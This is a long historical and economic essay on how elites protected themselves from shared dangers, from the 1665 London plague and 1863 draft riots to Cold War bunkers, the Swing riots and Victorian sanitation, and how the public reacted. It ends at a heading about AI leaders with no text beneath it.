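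The attitudes of people who stay in the public system matter more for the third link, but there is less evidence about them. Busemeyer and Iversen cite research by Cammett, Lynch and Bilev that associates the privatisation of health care with lower trust in government. Kullberg and colleagues describe a European study in which people's opinions of their health systems improved at first after privatisation reforms, because they had more choice, then worsened as costs rose and access became harder. This suggests that people judge private provision largely by its effect on their own care, and may tolerate other people's advantages as long as their own care doesn't get worse.

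### Private schools and gated communities

People may also pay for private services because public ones have declined, as the Cato Institute argued in reply to Reich. Downes and Killeen (2024), in *When Schools Spend Less, Do Families Spend More*, found no significant relationship between American families' spending on private schooling or extra lessons and spending by local public schools. This counts somewhat against the Cato Institute's explanation, at least for schools, although a school can get worse without spending less. The finding does not show whether parents who pay for private education vote against school budgets.

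Gated communities are more visible than private lessons or insurance, so they could do more to change how outsiders see the rich. But if a survey found less trust among their residents, self-selection could again be the reason, because people who want less contact with their neighbours may be more likely to move there. Outsiders may also mind a gated community less if it brings jobs or better services to their area.

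## Unequal protection in plague, war and the nuclear age

Unequal protection in an epidemic or a war can decide who dies. That gives people more reason to object to it than to a gated community, which outsiders may resent but which seldom puts their lives at risk. Even so, reactions in British and American emergencies since the seventeenth century have ranged from deadly riots to near indifference.

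### Flight from London in 1665

Plague killed about 68,000 Londoners in 1665, out of a population of almost half a million. Doctors had no cure and generally considered flight the best protection. In his 1667 eyewitness account, *Gods Terrible Voice in the City*, Thomas Vincent wrote that lords and gentry left first, followed by rich tradesmen, and that by July the "middle sort" were leaving too. The poor stayed because they could not afford to leave. King Charles II moved his court to Salisbury and later to Oxford.

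Rich Londoners had some protection even if they stayed in the city during a plague. Cummins, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2016), in *Living standards and plague in London, 1560–1665*, used burial and baptism records to track the disease by parish. In the plague of 1563, deaths in the central parishes rose to 6.3 times their usual level, the largest increase in the city. By 1665, when the rich had gathered in those parishes, the increase there was less than half that in the poorer districts outside the walls. In a summary for the economics network CEPR, they attribute part of this change to flight but most of it to lower death rates.

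Nobody could have kept the exodus from London secret. Printed sheets called Bills of Mortality listed the deaths in each parish every week, and Londoners used them to decide when to leave. In *17th Century*, a lecture on the London plagues, Stephen Porter says people were already leaving by the time plague was killing 100 a week.

Clergymen and doctors drew the angriest criticism. *A Pulpit to Be Let*, a sheet of verse from 1665, mocked the ministers who "run to 'scape the storm" and praised those who stayed. Vincent also blamed the absent ministers, but he excused ordinary citizens who left, because trade had stopped and crowding might have spread the infection faster.

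People evidently judged flight from plague by the duties of the person who fled. In *Plagues, morality and the place of medicine in early modern England*, Wallis (2006) argues that contemporaries expected magistrates and clergy to stay but thought physicians had no special obligation to. Porter nevertheless reports fierce resentment of physicians who left, who replied that their patients had already gone. Wallis attributes much of the criticism in 1665 to rival practitioners who wanted to break the College of Physicians' monopoly.

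The best-known riot of the epidemic was over quarantine, under which officials locked healthy people into houses with the sick. When they sealed the first house in the parish of St Giles, a crowd broke down the door and released the people inside.

The Lord Mayor, Sir John Lawrence, and most other civic leaders stayed in London and organised quarantine, burials and the food supply. Harding (2015) notes in *1665* that social order largely held. The leaders' work may be why the king's absence did so little harm to his authority. The Bishop of London threatened to replace clergy who did not return.

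Nonconformists (Protestant ministers who had lost their posts for refusing to accept the Church of England's rules) had meanwhile taken over some of the empty pulpits. Parliament responded with the Five Mile Act, which banned them from living near towns where they had preached. The blog Great Ejection (2020) cautions that the law had other causes too.

This religious quarrel also affected who got the blame. Richard Baxter, a leading Nonconformist, wrote in 1679 that the rich had "left the poor to misery and death" while ministers like his friends stayed to help them. Dunan-Page (2023) argues in *The Nonconformist Clergy and the London Plague of 1665* that the Nonconformists' heroic reputation rested on a handful of preachers whom Baxter and others publicised. Some Church of England ministers also preached throughout the epidemic. Baxter admitted that most of the ministers who stayed were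 unmarried and so had less to lose. He knew of only one minister who had died of plague in the city, and of two who had fled and died in the country.

### Paying to avoid the draft in 1863

In March 1863, during the American Civil War, Congress passed the Enrollment Act, which let the federal government draft men aged 20 to 45. A drafted man could avoid service if he hired a substitute or paid the government $300. American Heritage estimates that an average New York workingman was lucky to earn $500 a year.

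The exemption was written into the law, where anyone could read it. *Draft Evasion in the North during the Civil War, 1863-1865* (Levine, 1981) quotes a parody that soldiers sang, with the line "We hadn't no 300 dollars and so we come along". In the weeks before the first New York draft lottery, antiwar editors attacked the law and Democratic politicians warned that freed slaves would flood the city, according to Harris in *The New York City Draft Riots of 1863*. White workers complained that the government sold them for $300 while a slave cost $1,000.

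Perri found in *The Economics of US Civil War Conscription* that the $300 exemption fee capped the price of substitutes, since nobody would pay a substitute much more than the government charged for an exemption. Without the fee, the price would have risen and only richer men could have escaped the draft. Few of the fee's critics accepted this defence.

The riots began on 13 July 1863, two days after the lottery opened, and lasted until troops restored order on 16 July. Crowds burned a draft office, fought the police and attacked well-dressed men as "$300 men". They also hunted Black New Yorkers. One mob hanged Abraham Franklin, aged 23, in front of his mother, as History News Network's *The Real Story of the 'Draft Riots'* recounts. Another beat Peter Heuston, a 63-year-old Mohawk war veteran they took to be Black, to death. Rioters burned down an orphanage for Black children. The Kirkus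 review of the historian Iver Bernstein's *The New York City Draft Riots* gives a death toll of 105. Irish Americans dominated the crowds, but Bernstein (2023) notes in *The Volcano Under the City* that many Irish New Yorkers kept out of the violence or fought the mobs.

Resentment of the rich cannot explain these murders, because Black New Yorkers had neither written the law nor profited from it, although the draft did not yet apply to them because the government did not recognise them as citizens. Many white workers feared that emancipation would bring competition for their jobs, and many Democrats opposed a war to end slavery. The exemption gave people with these grievances an occasion to riot and a slogan, but some of the rioters would probably have opposed any draft.

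Officials first responded by helping men buy their way out of the draft. William Tweed, the future boss of New York's Democratic machine, organised a committee that raised money to pay the $300 for men who did not want to serve, according to HistoryNet's *The Devil's Own Work*. Few New Yorkers served as conscripts. Congress abolished the payment for most men in July 1864, largely because it raised money when the army needed soldiers, but drafted men could still hire substitutes. If Perri is right about the price ceiling, removing the most hated clause in the law meant that men needed even more money to avoid service.

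The draft also took far fewer poor men than the rioters had expected. Four drafts called for 776,829 men, but Levine counts only 46,347 who had to serve. In *Battle Cry of Freedom* (1988), the historian James McPherson estimated that about 87,000 others paid the fee and 74,000 provided substitutes. So many men could hardly all have been rich, and local funds like Tweed's helped some of them. Tyler Anbinder's study of draft records, summarised in Civil War Librarian's *Which Poor Man's Fight?* (2007), found that the draft did not take immigrants disproportionately.

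The rioters could not have known this in July 1863. They were angry about the inequality they expected, and the law had given them good reason to expect it. More than 20% of drafted men never reported for duty, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Draft and the Draft Riots of 1863*. This fits Levi's theory that people refuse burdens they consider unfair, but men who were only afraid of being killed would also have stayed away.

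### Shelters in the London Blitz

On 7 September 1940, the first night of the Blitz, German bombs killed 436 Londoners and injured 1,666, according to Past Tense's *Today in London's radical history* (2016). The East End suffered badly because it was close to the docks, and many of its residents had no good shelter nearby. In the West End, the Savoy Hotel had turned its underground banqueting hall into a shelter for guests. Spartacus Educational's *Deep Underground Shelters* recounts that the socialite Lady Diana Cooper felt "quite secure" sheltering at the Dorchester, another grand hotel, with company that included the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax. Some wealthy families had sent their children to North America.

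Red Pepper's *Storming the Savoy* recounts that the hotels advertised their shelters, and that building workers had described the Savoy's shelter to Communist organisers in Stepney, in the East End. Spitalfields Life's *When Max Levitas Stormed the Savoy* (2018) quotes a passage from the Communist newspaper, the Daily Worker, contrasting East End conditions with those of hotel guests "tucked into bed by servants".

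On 12 September about 200 East Enders occupied the shelter at the Mayfair Hotel, but Past Tense (2017) suggests the newspapers took little notice. Two nights later the Communist organiser Phil Piratin led a group that included children into the Savoy. Piratin remembered about 70 people, while The Independent's review of Matthew Sweet's *The West End Front* puts the number at 40. The group arrived during an air raid and demanded tea, bread and butter, so the managers had to choose between sending them out into the raid and upsetting the hotel's guests. The managers let them stay, and they left peacefully after the all-clear.

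The Underground mattered to far more people. Holford explains in *The Savoy Hotel* that officials did not want Londoners to shelter in the stations because they feared a defeatist "shelter" mentality. But on 8 September a crowd forced its way into Liverpool Street station, and elsewhere people bought tickets and refused to leave. The government gave way. By the end of September about 177,000 people were sleeping in the stations, and officials began to provide bunks and toilets. The crowds in the stations had started a week before the events at the Savoy and probably did more to change the policy, though left-wing accounts naturally emphasise the Savoy.

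Even then, most Londoners sheltered at home or not at all. In a November count, only about 4% were in the Underground. The government also agreed to build new deep shelters, which Communists had demanded since before the war, but did not open them to the public until 1944. In January 1941 it banned the Daily Worker.

The Communist Party had its own reason to embarrass the government, because it opposed the war while Stalin's pact with Hitler lasted, but the discontent was real. The politician Harold Nicolson wrote in his diary on 17 September that people in the East End had reportedly booed even the King and Queen. He also recorded another politician's opinion that there might have been a revolution if the Germans had not bombed the rich districts too.

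The King and Queen had decided not to leave the country or send their daughters abroad. They spent their days in London, although they usually slept at Windsor Castle. On 13 September, the day before the Savoy protest, bombs hit Buckingham Palace while they were there. The Queen said that she could now "look the East End in the face". The public seems to have valued the couple's willingness to take some of the same risk, even though they were still much safer than a docker's family.

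Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), believed that shared danger had made the British readier to share resources and encouraged the government to take more responsibility for welfare. Later historians doubted that the country had been so united. In *The Myth of the Blitz* (1991), Angus Calder argued that the familiar picture of cheerful solidarity owed much to propaganda. John Macnicol found that the evacuation of poor city children, which Titmuss thought had awakened sympathy for them, often confirmed their hosts' prejudices. The Savoy protest supports their doubts, but a country can accept common sacrifices despite class resentment, and few people who were angry about the shelters wanted to surrender to Germany.

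### Bunkers for officials

During the Cold War, the British government prepared 12 underground headquarters called regional seats of government, or RSGs. If a nuclear attack destroyed central government, a small staff in each one would run its part of the country. Very few people outside the government knew about them until 1963. That February, a handful of activists from the Committee of 100, a radical anti-nuclear group, twice visited the village of Warren Row in Berkshire. The University of Brighton's *Check out online article and podcast about the 'Spies for Peace'* describes how they got inside RSG-6 and documented what they found.

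They published their findings anonymously on 11 April, calling themselves Spies for Peace. According to Peace News, copies went to newspapers, members of Parliament, well-known peace campaigners and MI5, the security service. The pamphlet named several of the sites and gave their telephone numbers. It described official exercises in which a nuclear attack reduced the country to chaos.

The newspaper report *U.K. Security Scare* describes how hundreds of people left the annual anti-nuclear march from Aldermaston at Easter to demonstrate at RSG-6. Others copied the pamphlet faster than the police could stop them. Students at a national conference returned from lunch to find nearly 500 shortened copies on their seats, according to libcom (2017). Detectives received the names of about 200 civilians who had taken part in exercises at the bunkers, but never caught the authors.

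The US government built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury resort in West Virginia about 250 miles from Washington. It had dormitories, meeting chambers and food for months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) describes how technicians maintained it under the cover of a television repair business, which also repaired the hotel's televisions. The bunker stayed secret for more than three decades, despite clues such as a small-town airport that could take the largest jets, until the journalist Ted Gup exposed it in The Washington Post in 1992.

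According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*, the leaders of both parties said that very few people in Congress had known about the bunker. It therefore cannot have made most members more careless about nuclear war. Even those who knew about it had reason to doubt its value. Former House Speaker Tip O'Neill told Gup that he lost interest when he learned that his wife could not come. By the 1960s, Soviet missiles could also have reached Washington in about half an hour, leaving little time to travel 250 miles.

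### Does a surviving government serve everyone?

Supporters of the British bunkers said they were for the public's benefit. NZPA-Reuter's *'Mercy Scheme'* relayed a Daily Mail report that the RSGs were the headquarters of a plan to save up to 45 million people. This argument has some merit, as it does for a head of state's bunker, because somebody would have to distribute food and restore communications after an attack. An enemy may also be less tempted to strike first if it cannot destroy the government in a single attack.

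The bunkers were also cheap. The Greenbrier cost $14 million to build, about eight cents per American at the time, so cancelling it would not have paid for public shelters. Switzerland later came close to protecting both its officials and its people, but that took a much larger commitment.

The argument is weaker as a defence of everything the government kept secret. A bunker's location has to be secret if the enemy would otherwise destroy it. But voters had good reason to want to know how badly the official exercises had gone, since the results were relevant to whether Britain should rely on nuclear weapons at all. The exercises also cast doubt on the value of the bunkers, because a regional government would have been of limited use in a region that had collapsed into chaos.

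The authorities conceded little in public. By September 1963 the home secretary, Henry Brooke, had accepted that people should have more information. Walter (1988), a member of Spies for Peace, considered the disclosure one of the most successful single actions of the old anti-nuclear movement, but it did not persuade Britain to give up nuclear weapons. In America, congressional leaders condemned The Washington Post for publishing the story, though House Majority Leader Richard Gephardt called the bunker "a relic of the Cold War". The government decommissioned the bunker three years later, and the hotel later sold tours for $30, according to Time's *A Brief History of the Greenbrier Resort*.

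Neither exposure seems to have done the government involved much lasting damage. The most obvious explanation is that no bombs fell, so nobody outside a bunker died while officials survived inside it. The Greenbrier story also broke after the Soviet Union had collapsed. If Spies for Peace had published six months earlier, during the Cuban missile crisis, their readers might have been much angrier.

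Places in the bunkers also came with the job, and nobody could buy one. A congressional scandal in 1992 involved a more personal privilege, penalty-free overdrafts at the House's own bank. Hundreds of current and former representatives had overdrawn their accounts, and the affair helped end many careers. The sums were often small, but voters could see no public purpose in a free overdraft.

### When people objected

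Secrecy delayed anger about the bunkers but did not make it worse once they were revealed. People reacted most violently to the $300 payment, which Congress had written into a published law. When a privilege is public, people have time to organise against it, and they resent it most easily while they are still in danger.

Whether someone buys protection or receives it with an office matters mainly because offices come with duties. People seem to tolerate protection that helps someone do a necessary job and to resent it when it helps someone avoid one. Vincent excused merchants who used their money to leave London but condemned ministers who abandoned their parishes. A minister had to be present to do his work in an epidemic, whereas a legislator has to survive a nuclear attack to do any work after it.

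The draft exemption was also unusual because the government was selling an escape from a danger it had created. Nobody thought that London's merchants had caused the plague, and Germany was dropping the bombs in 1940. Anti-nuclear campaigners did believe that their government was making war more likely while preparing to survive it. Most of the public did not join them, perhaps because they blamed the Soviet Union or thought that nuclear weapons kept them safe.

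Escapes also differ in whether they leave somebody else worse off. The army needed a certain number of men, so when one man bought his way out, it had to find another. A family that fled the plague did not increase its poor neighbours' risk of infection, though it took away their trade and might carry the disease to a village. In 1940 the locked Underground stations were a more serious grievance than the hotel shelters, because the stations could protect thousands of people at once and the government was keeping people out.

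Public anger did not clearly drive elites to withdraw further in any of these cases, contrary to the fifth link in the claim. Officials more often widened access to protection or removed a privilege, although Parliament responded to the empty pulpits mainly by punishing the men who had filled them. The New York riots came closest to a revolt against the state's authority, but they are also the case where anger at the rich is hardest to separate from other motives.

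These explanations are only suggestions. Four cases are too few to separate this many possible causes, and people remember these four largely because somebody protested or exposed a secret. Emergencies in which the rich escaped and nobody complained leave fewer records. Much of the evidence comes from preachers, Communists and peace campaigners who wanted to shame the authorities, and none of it includes before-and-after surveys. A fairer test would start with emergencies chosen without regard to how the public reacted.

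## Industrialisation in Britain and the United States

Plagues and wars usually end within a few years, but industrialisation exposed people in Britain and the United States to unemployment, dangerous work and filthy cities for generations, while making some of their employers very rich. Records survive from thousands of places, including many where nobody protested, so researchers can compare towns and villages that faced different dangers.

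### Who gained from the machines

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that the economic record largely supported him. British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. Real wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

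Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates of national output and found a smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by only 16% and real wages by 12%. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850. Crafts also argued that workers' share of national income hardly changed. Calculating that share means comparing wages with the prices of what workers made, such as cotton cloth, rather than what they bought, such as bread. Cloth was becoming much cheaper, so wages could take up the same share of an employer's sales even though workers could not buy much more food. Profits still grew, but mostly at the expense of landowners' rents.

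If Crafts is right, workers' living standards rose slowly mainly because the whole economy grew slowly. The landowners who dominated Parliament were not the group that gained the most. But some groups of workers fared worse than the national average, losing a large part of their income because of a single machine.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing, the work of beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of English farm labourers' winter income before machines took it over. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began a wave of unrest that spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine-breaking, looting and attacks on the authorities. Many farmers and landowners received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", the mythical figure after whom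 the riots are named.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in agricultural surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

That difference could understate or overstate the machines' effect. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or the parishes with machines may have been more restless for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, although they had not been more restless in earlier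 decades. By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

The effect of a single machine was probably much smaller, because most machines were not recorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a published advertisement mentioning one. If the records include about one machine in nine, each machine, recorded or not, would have led to about 0.7 riots.

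The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby. Caprettini and Voth, following Hirschman, argue that labourers who could leave for a job in town had less need to protest. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, which deprived labourers of a place to graze a cow. These comparisons are weaker evidence because they do not use the soil method.

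The farmers who bought the machines kept the profits, while labourers lost their winter work. But the farmers did not stay safe for long, as rioters burned their barns and haystacks. An early draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas, though the published abstract omits this finding.

The riots are much weaker evidence that people had stopped accepting the government's right to rule. In 1834, a royal commission investigating the causes attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the rest to agitators or beer shops. A government-appointed commission might have preferred that answer, but historians have also found little sign of an organised political movement among the rioters.

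### A frightened electorate

The labourers could not vote. At most 3% of the English population could, including landowners, tenant farmers and some tradesmen in small market towns. In March 1831 the House of Commons voted by 302 to 301 to approve a bill to extend the franchise. The Whig prime minister, Earl Grey, knew he needed a larger majority and called an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform.

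Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, examined whether the riots affected the 1831 election result. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results of reform candidates (Whigs and a few Radicals) with those in earlier elections. These candidates won 42.9% of seats in 1830 and 56.6% in 1831. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in their share. Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the swing. However, the average constituency had 9.4 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points per riot would explain closer to a third.

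Their other methods give larger effects. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that did not, they estimated that the riots raised the reformers' share by about 14 points. They also used each constituency's travelling distance from Sevenoaks in Kent, because unrest had spread from there along the roads. This distance affected how many riots a constituency had but should not have affected its vote in any other way, once they allowed for its links with London and other towns. This method gives an effect large enough to explain the entire swing.

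Two checks support a causal interpretation. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect in 1831, so voters seem to have responded to nearby danger rather than to news of riots elsewhere.

This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which elites share power to avoid a revolution. It also suggests that distance could make an elite less willing to compromise. But fear may not have been the only motive. Some tenant farmers sympathised with their labourers and blamed high rents and church tithes for low wages, so they may have voted for reform because of their own grievances.

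The rioters themselves gained little politically. The Great Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, and gave seats to large industrial towns. It gave the vote to some of the people just below the elite, but farm labourers still could not vote. The riots had frightened the elite, and the same Whig government had sent troops against the rioters. Courts passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19.

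### Could the rich escape the city?

Edwin Chadwick's 1842 report on sanitary conditions gave the average age at death in Manchester as 38 for professionals and gentry and 17 for labourers. In rural Rutland the figures were 52 and 38, so the average for Manchester's professionals and gentry was the same as for Rutland's labourers. These averages are low partly because so many children died, and they depend on how many young children each group had. But they suggest that money protected people a great deal in Manchester without making the city safe.

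In *Zorg en de staat* (1989, published in English as *In Care of the State*), the Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan argued that such incomplete protection helped create public services. Cholera killed 18,000 people in England in 1832 and about as many in Paris alone. City dwellers learned from the disease, and from crime and riots, that one household's poverty could endanger another. De Swaan thought these dangers persuaded the rich to accept permanent police forces and sanitary inspectors, who had powers over wealthy landlords as well as their tenants.

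Cholera did not bring rich and poor together at first. Some slum dwellers believed the elite had plotted to poison them, while many of the rich blamed the disease on the immorality of the poor. People who could afford to move to cleaner districts did so, and de Swaan calls this the dominant strategy of nineteenth-century city dwellers. Residents of a wealthy district could then agree to pay for a park or better policing that poorer people lived too far away to benefit from.

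Sewers and piped water also reached the richer districts first. As de Swaan explains, the rich could buy clean water by the bottle and pay someone to take away their waste, and many disliked higher taxes. In England, landlords who opposed the cost of sanitation became known as the "dirty party". De Swaan suggests that the flush toilet eventually won over wealthy households. It was a private comfort, but it needed a steady water supply and a sewer. Developers used it to sell new houses, and the buyers' fees helped pay for reservoirs, pumping stations and main pipes. Once those existed, connecting the remaining slums was relatively cheap, and officials made connection compulsory. People argued for sanitation out of fear of epidemics, but private demand had more influence on when and where pipes were laid.

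Private protection eventually helped everyone in this case, because the rich had paid for much of a network that others could join. By contrast, a wall around one house does not lower the cost of a dam that would protect the whole town. The poor still had to wait to be connected, in some cities for decades, and they kept dying of waterborne diseases in the meantime.

Exposure sometimes produced much faster results. In the hot summer of 1858, the sewage in the Thames stank so badly that members of Parliament, whose building stands on the river, discussed moving out of London. After arguing for years about the plans and cost of new sewers, they passed a law to finance them within 18 days of its introduction. Engineers had already done much of the planning, so the smell mainly ended the delay.

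Evidence from American cities also supports de Swaan. In *Water, Race, and Disease* (2004), the economic historian Werner Troesken found that cities that denied Black residents decent schools still extended water and sewer lines to many of them. White residents feared that disease would spread, and in mixed neighbourhoods it was hard to lay pipes for white households alone. Cities with more segregated housing found it easier to leave Black districts unconnected.

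### Who voted for sewers

Chapman's *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* complicates the claim about elite withdrawal, which assumes that ordinary people want shared protection and the rich block it. The study uses the accounts of 150 towns in England and Wales between 1867 and 1900. Their elected councils spent most of their public works budgets on water, sewers and streets, and had to raise the money locally.

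Town spending was highest where about half of adult men could vote in town elections. Extending the vote from the rich to the middle class raised spending up to that point, but extending it further to poorer men lowered spending, by up to a quarter of what a typical town spent. Chapman argues that a family short of food had good reason to prefer lower taxes to a new sewer. He also compared towns where national reforms between 1869 and 1878 gave poor men the vote with towns where the reforms made little difference, and found that spending grew more slowly in the first group. *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure* (Chapman, 2018) found a similar effect from a reform in 1894.

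An earlier study by Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2008) reached almost the opposite conclusion about the rich. They examined 75 towns in three separate years and found that spending was lowest at intermediate levels of the franchise. They argued that urban elites had driven sanitary improvement and that middle-class taxpayers resisted the cost. Chapman attributes the disagreement to his larger and more complete dataset, which is a good reason to give his results more weight.

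If Chapman is right, de Swaan's frightened elites did less for sanitation than the middle class did. The richest voters could protect themselves by moving, while the middle class could afford sewers but could not always afford to live far from the slums. Blaming poor voters for the state of the cities would still be unfair. *Death or Taxes?*, Chapman's thesis on the same subject, found that limited tax bases and limited access to loans held back towns' spending, and suggested that help from the national government could have sped up investment.

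### Elites who feel less threatened

If fear of the poor encouraged elites to build public services, elites who feel safe should do less. In *Elite Perceptions of Poverty and Inequality*, Reis and Moore examined whether elites in Brazil, Bangladesh, Haiti, South Africa and the Philippines feared the poor as European elites once had. For most, such fears were not a prominent reason to reduce poverty. *How do Bangladesh Elites Understand Poverty?* (1999) reports that the Bangladeshi elite considered poverty important but not urgent, and did not feel threatened by poor people.

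In Brazil, by contrast, fear of the consequences of poverty was not enough to make the elites surveyed in the 1990s volunteer to pay for reducing it. *Poverty in the Eyes of Brazilian Elites* (Reis, 2010) describes the survey, which covered about 320 politicians, senior officials, business leaders and union leaders and was followed by 80 long interviews. De Swaan had argued that elites act on poverty only if they believe that it harms them, that something can be done about it, and that they share the responsibility for doing it. The Brazilian elites met the first two conditions but not the third. When asked to choose the best way to reduce inequality, 31% chose land reform, though only 7% of business leaders did. Fewer than 3% chose a tax on wealth.

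Private protection may be one reason for the lack of urgency elsewhere. In *Cities, sewers and poverty*, Chaplin (1999) partly explains India's case this way. The Indian middle class captured most of the basic services that cities provided, and modern medicine and engineering reduced its risk of catching diseases from people without sanitation. It therefore put less pressure on governments than the British middle class had in the nineteenth century, when families could move uphill but had no antibiotics.

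These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of insulation, because the countries also differ from Victorian Britain in wealth, history and the strength of their governments. *Elites, Poverty, and Development* (Hossain, Moore and colleagues, 1999) argues that elites' ideas about poverty are fairly easy to change and do not simply follow from their economic interests. If so, people who are personally safe might still support public action when given a good argument for it.

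### Private armies in the United States

American industrialists could buy protection against strikers. Allan Pinkerton founded a detective agency in Chicago around 1850, and by the 1880s it was supplying companies with armed guards and spies. Pennsylvania also let railways and coal companies appoint their own police, with the powers of public officers. These police protected the companies legally as well as physically, because the state had lent its authority to one side of a dispute.

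The best-known confrontation took place in 1892 at Andrew Carnegie's steelworks in Homestead, near Pittsburgh. Carnegie was in Scotland and had left his manager, Henry Clay Frick, in charge. Frick wanted to cut pay and break the union. He surrounded the works with a high fence topped with barbed wire, locked the workers out and hired 300 Pinkerton guards. When the guards arrived by river on 6 July, workers and townspeople met them on the bank. The two sides fought for most of the day, and about ten people died. The guards surrendered, and a crowd beat them as they came ashore.

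Rich Americans still relied on the state when their own guards were not enough. After Frick's private force failed, the governor of Pennsylvania sent about 8,000 militiamen. Under their protection the company brought in other workers, and the strike collapsed in November. Federal troops likewise helped to defeat the national railway strikes of 1877 and 1894. Rich Americans also strengthened the public forces that protected them. In the late 1870s, Astors and Vanderbilts were among the donors who paid for a new armoury for New York's Seventh Regiment.

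Many Americans nevertheless objected to private armies. Two days before the battle at Homestead, the new People's Party (the Populists), a movement of farmers and workers, had called the Pinkerton system "a menace to our liberties" and demanded its abolition. Its presidential candidate won 8.5% of the vote that November. Pittsburgh juries acquitted the Homestead strikers tried for murder, which suggests that some citizens would not help the authorities punish them.

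Congress held hearings and passed the Anti-Pinkerton Act in 1893, which barred only the federal government from employing the Pinkerton agency or similar organisations. Companies could still hire private guards, although several states restricted the use of armed men from elsewhere. The agency kept spying on unions until 1937, when it stopped after a Senate committee had exposed the practice.

None of this is clear evidence that Americans had stopped accepting their system of government. No opinion polls existed, and about three-quarters of eligible voters voted in the 1892 presidential election. Turnout was higher still in 1896, when the candidate favoured by big business won. Angry citizens mostly used the existing political system to demand changes, as Hirschman would expect of people who still thought their voice might count.

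### Did reform answer a crisis of legitimacy?

Over the next few decades, the United States introduced a permanent federal income tax, direct election of senators, food safety laws and compensation for injured workers. Public anger at the rich helped some of these reforms to pass. The Populists had campaigned for an income tax and direct elections in 1892, and the country adopted both through constitutional amendments in 1913. But a delay of two decades is long for an emergency concession, and other groups had their own reasons to support reform.

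The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that large companies often sought federal regulation because it limited competition and could protect them from stricter state laws. Workers' compensation also had business support. Before states introduced it, an injured worker usually had to sue and prove the employer's negligence. The economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor concluded in *A Prelude to the Welfare State* (2000) that employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain from replacing these lawsuits with predictable payments. Both explanations could hold even if elites did not fear losing their right to rule.

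A coal strike in 1902 shows how a shared danger could change the government's response. The miners produced anthracite, which heated homes across the eastern cities, and winter was approaching. President Theodore Roosevelt threatened to have the army run the mines, and the banker J. P. Morgan helped persuade the owners to accept arbitration. The miners won a 10% pay rise but not recognition of their union. At Homestead, where keeping the steelworks shut would have left few city households cold, the government had sent troops to protect the company.

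Taxes on the rich rose most during the First World War. The top rate of federal income tax was 7% in 1913 and 77% in 1918. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared many countries in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) and found that such increases came mainly with mass mobilisation for war, while extending the vote had little effect. They argue that people wanted the rich to compensate for an unequal sacrifice, because poorer men were sent to fight while some companies profited from the war. This was closer to a crisis of legitimacy than what prompted most of the peacetime reforms. The Civil War exemption had let men pay to avoid service, whereas the rich were now taxed more because others had to serve.

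### Why elites gave ground

According to the fifth link in the claim, elites who face unrest will buy more insulation. Some did, as the Pinkertons' business shows. But many also made concessions, because they depended on the people they might have liked to escape. In 1913 the carmaker Henry Ford had to hire more than 50,000 men to keep about 14,000 jobs filled. The next year he roughly doubled pay, to $5 a day for workers who met his conditions. In Britain, army doctors rejected so many unfit volunteers during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 that the government set up a committee to investigate the nation's health. In 1906 Parliament allowed local councils to provide school meals. Elites also had their own reason to want clean water for everyone, since servants and workmen could bring disease into the best neighbourhoods.

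In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that such dependence is not enough by itself. They believe new technology benefits most people only if it makes workers more useful to employers and workers have enough power to demand a share. On their account, early factory owners used machines mainly to replace and discipline workers. Wages improved later in the nineteenth century because railways and other industries created new kinds of work, and because unions and a wider franchise gave workers more influence.

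The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, reviewing the book for The Wall Street Journal, objected that it trusted the state too much to steer technology. McCloskey has long argued that innovation and competition did more than unions or legislation to raise ordinary people's living standards. The timing in Britain gives this view some support. Allen's figures show real wages growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before most working men could vote and before unions had secure legal status. In his model, which does not rely on politics to explain the change, high profits paid for investment, and wages rose with productivity once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology. Crafts estimates that workers' share of national income dipped briefly in the late eighteenth century and then rose slightly in the first half of the nineteenth, which would have left unions with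 little to restore.

Political power may still have mattered for things that wages do not measure, such as safer factories, shorter hours and sewers. McCloskey's explanation relies on dependence on workers as much as Acemoglu and Johnson's does, because competition raises wages only while employers need workers. They might not need them if machines could do nearly all the work.

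## What AI leaders have done to protect themselves, and how the public has reacted

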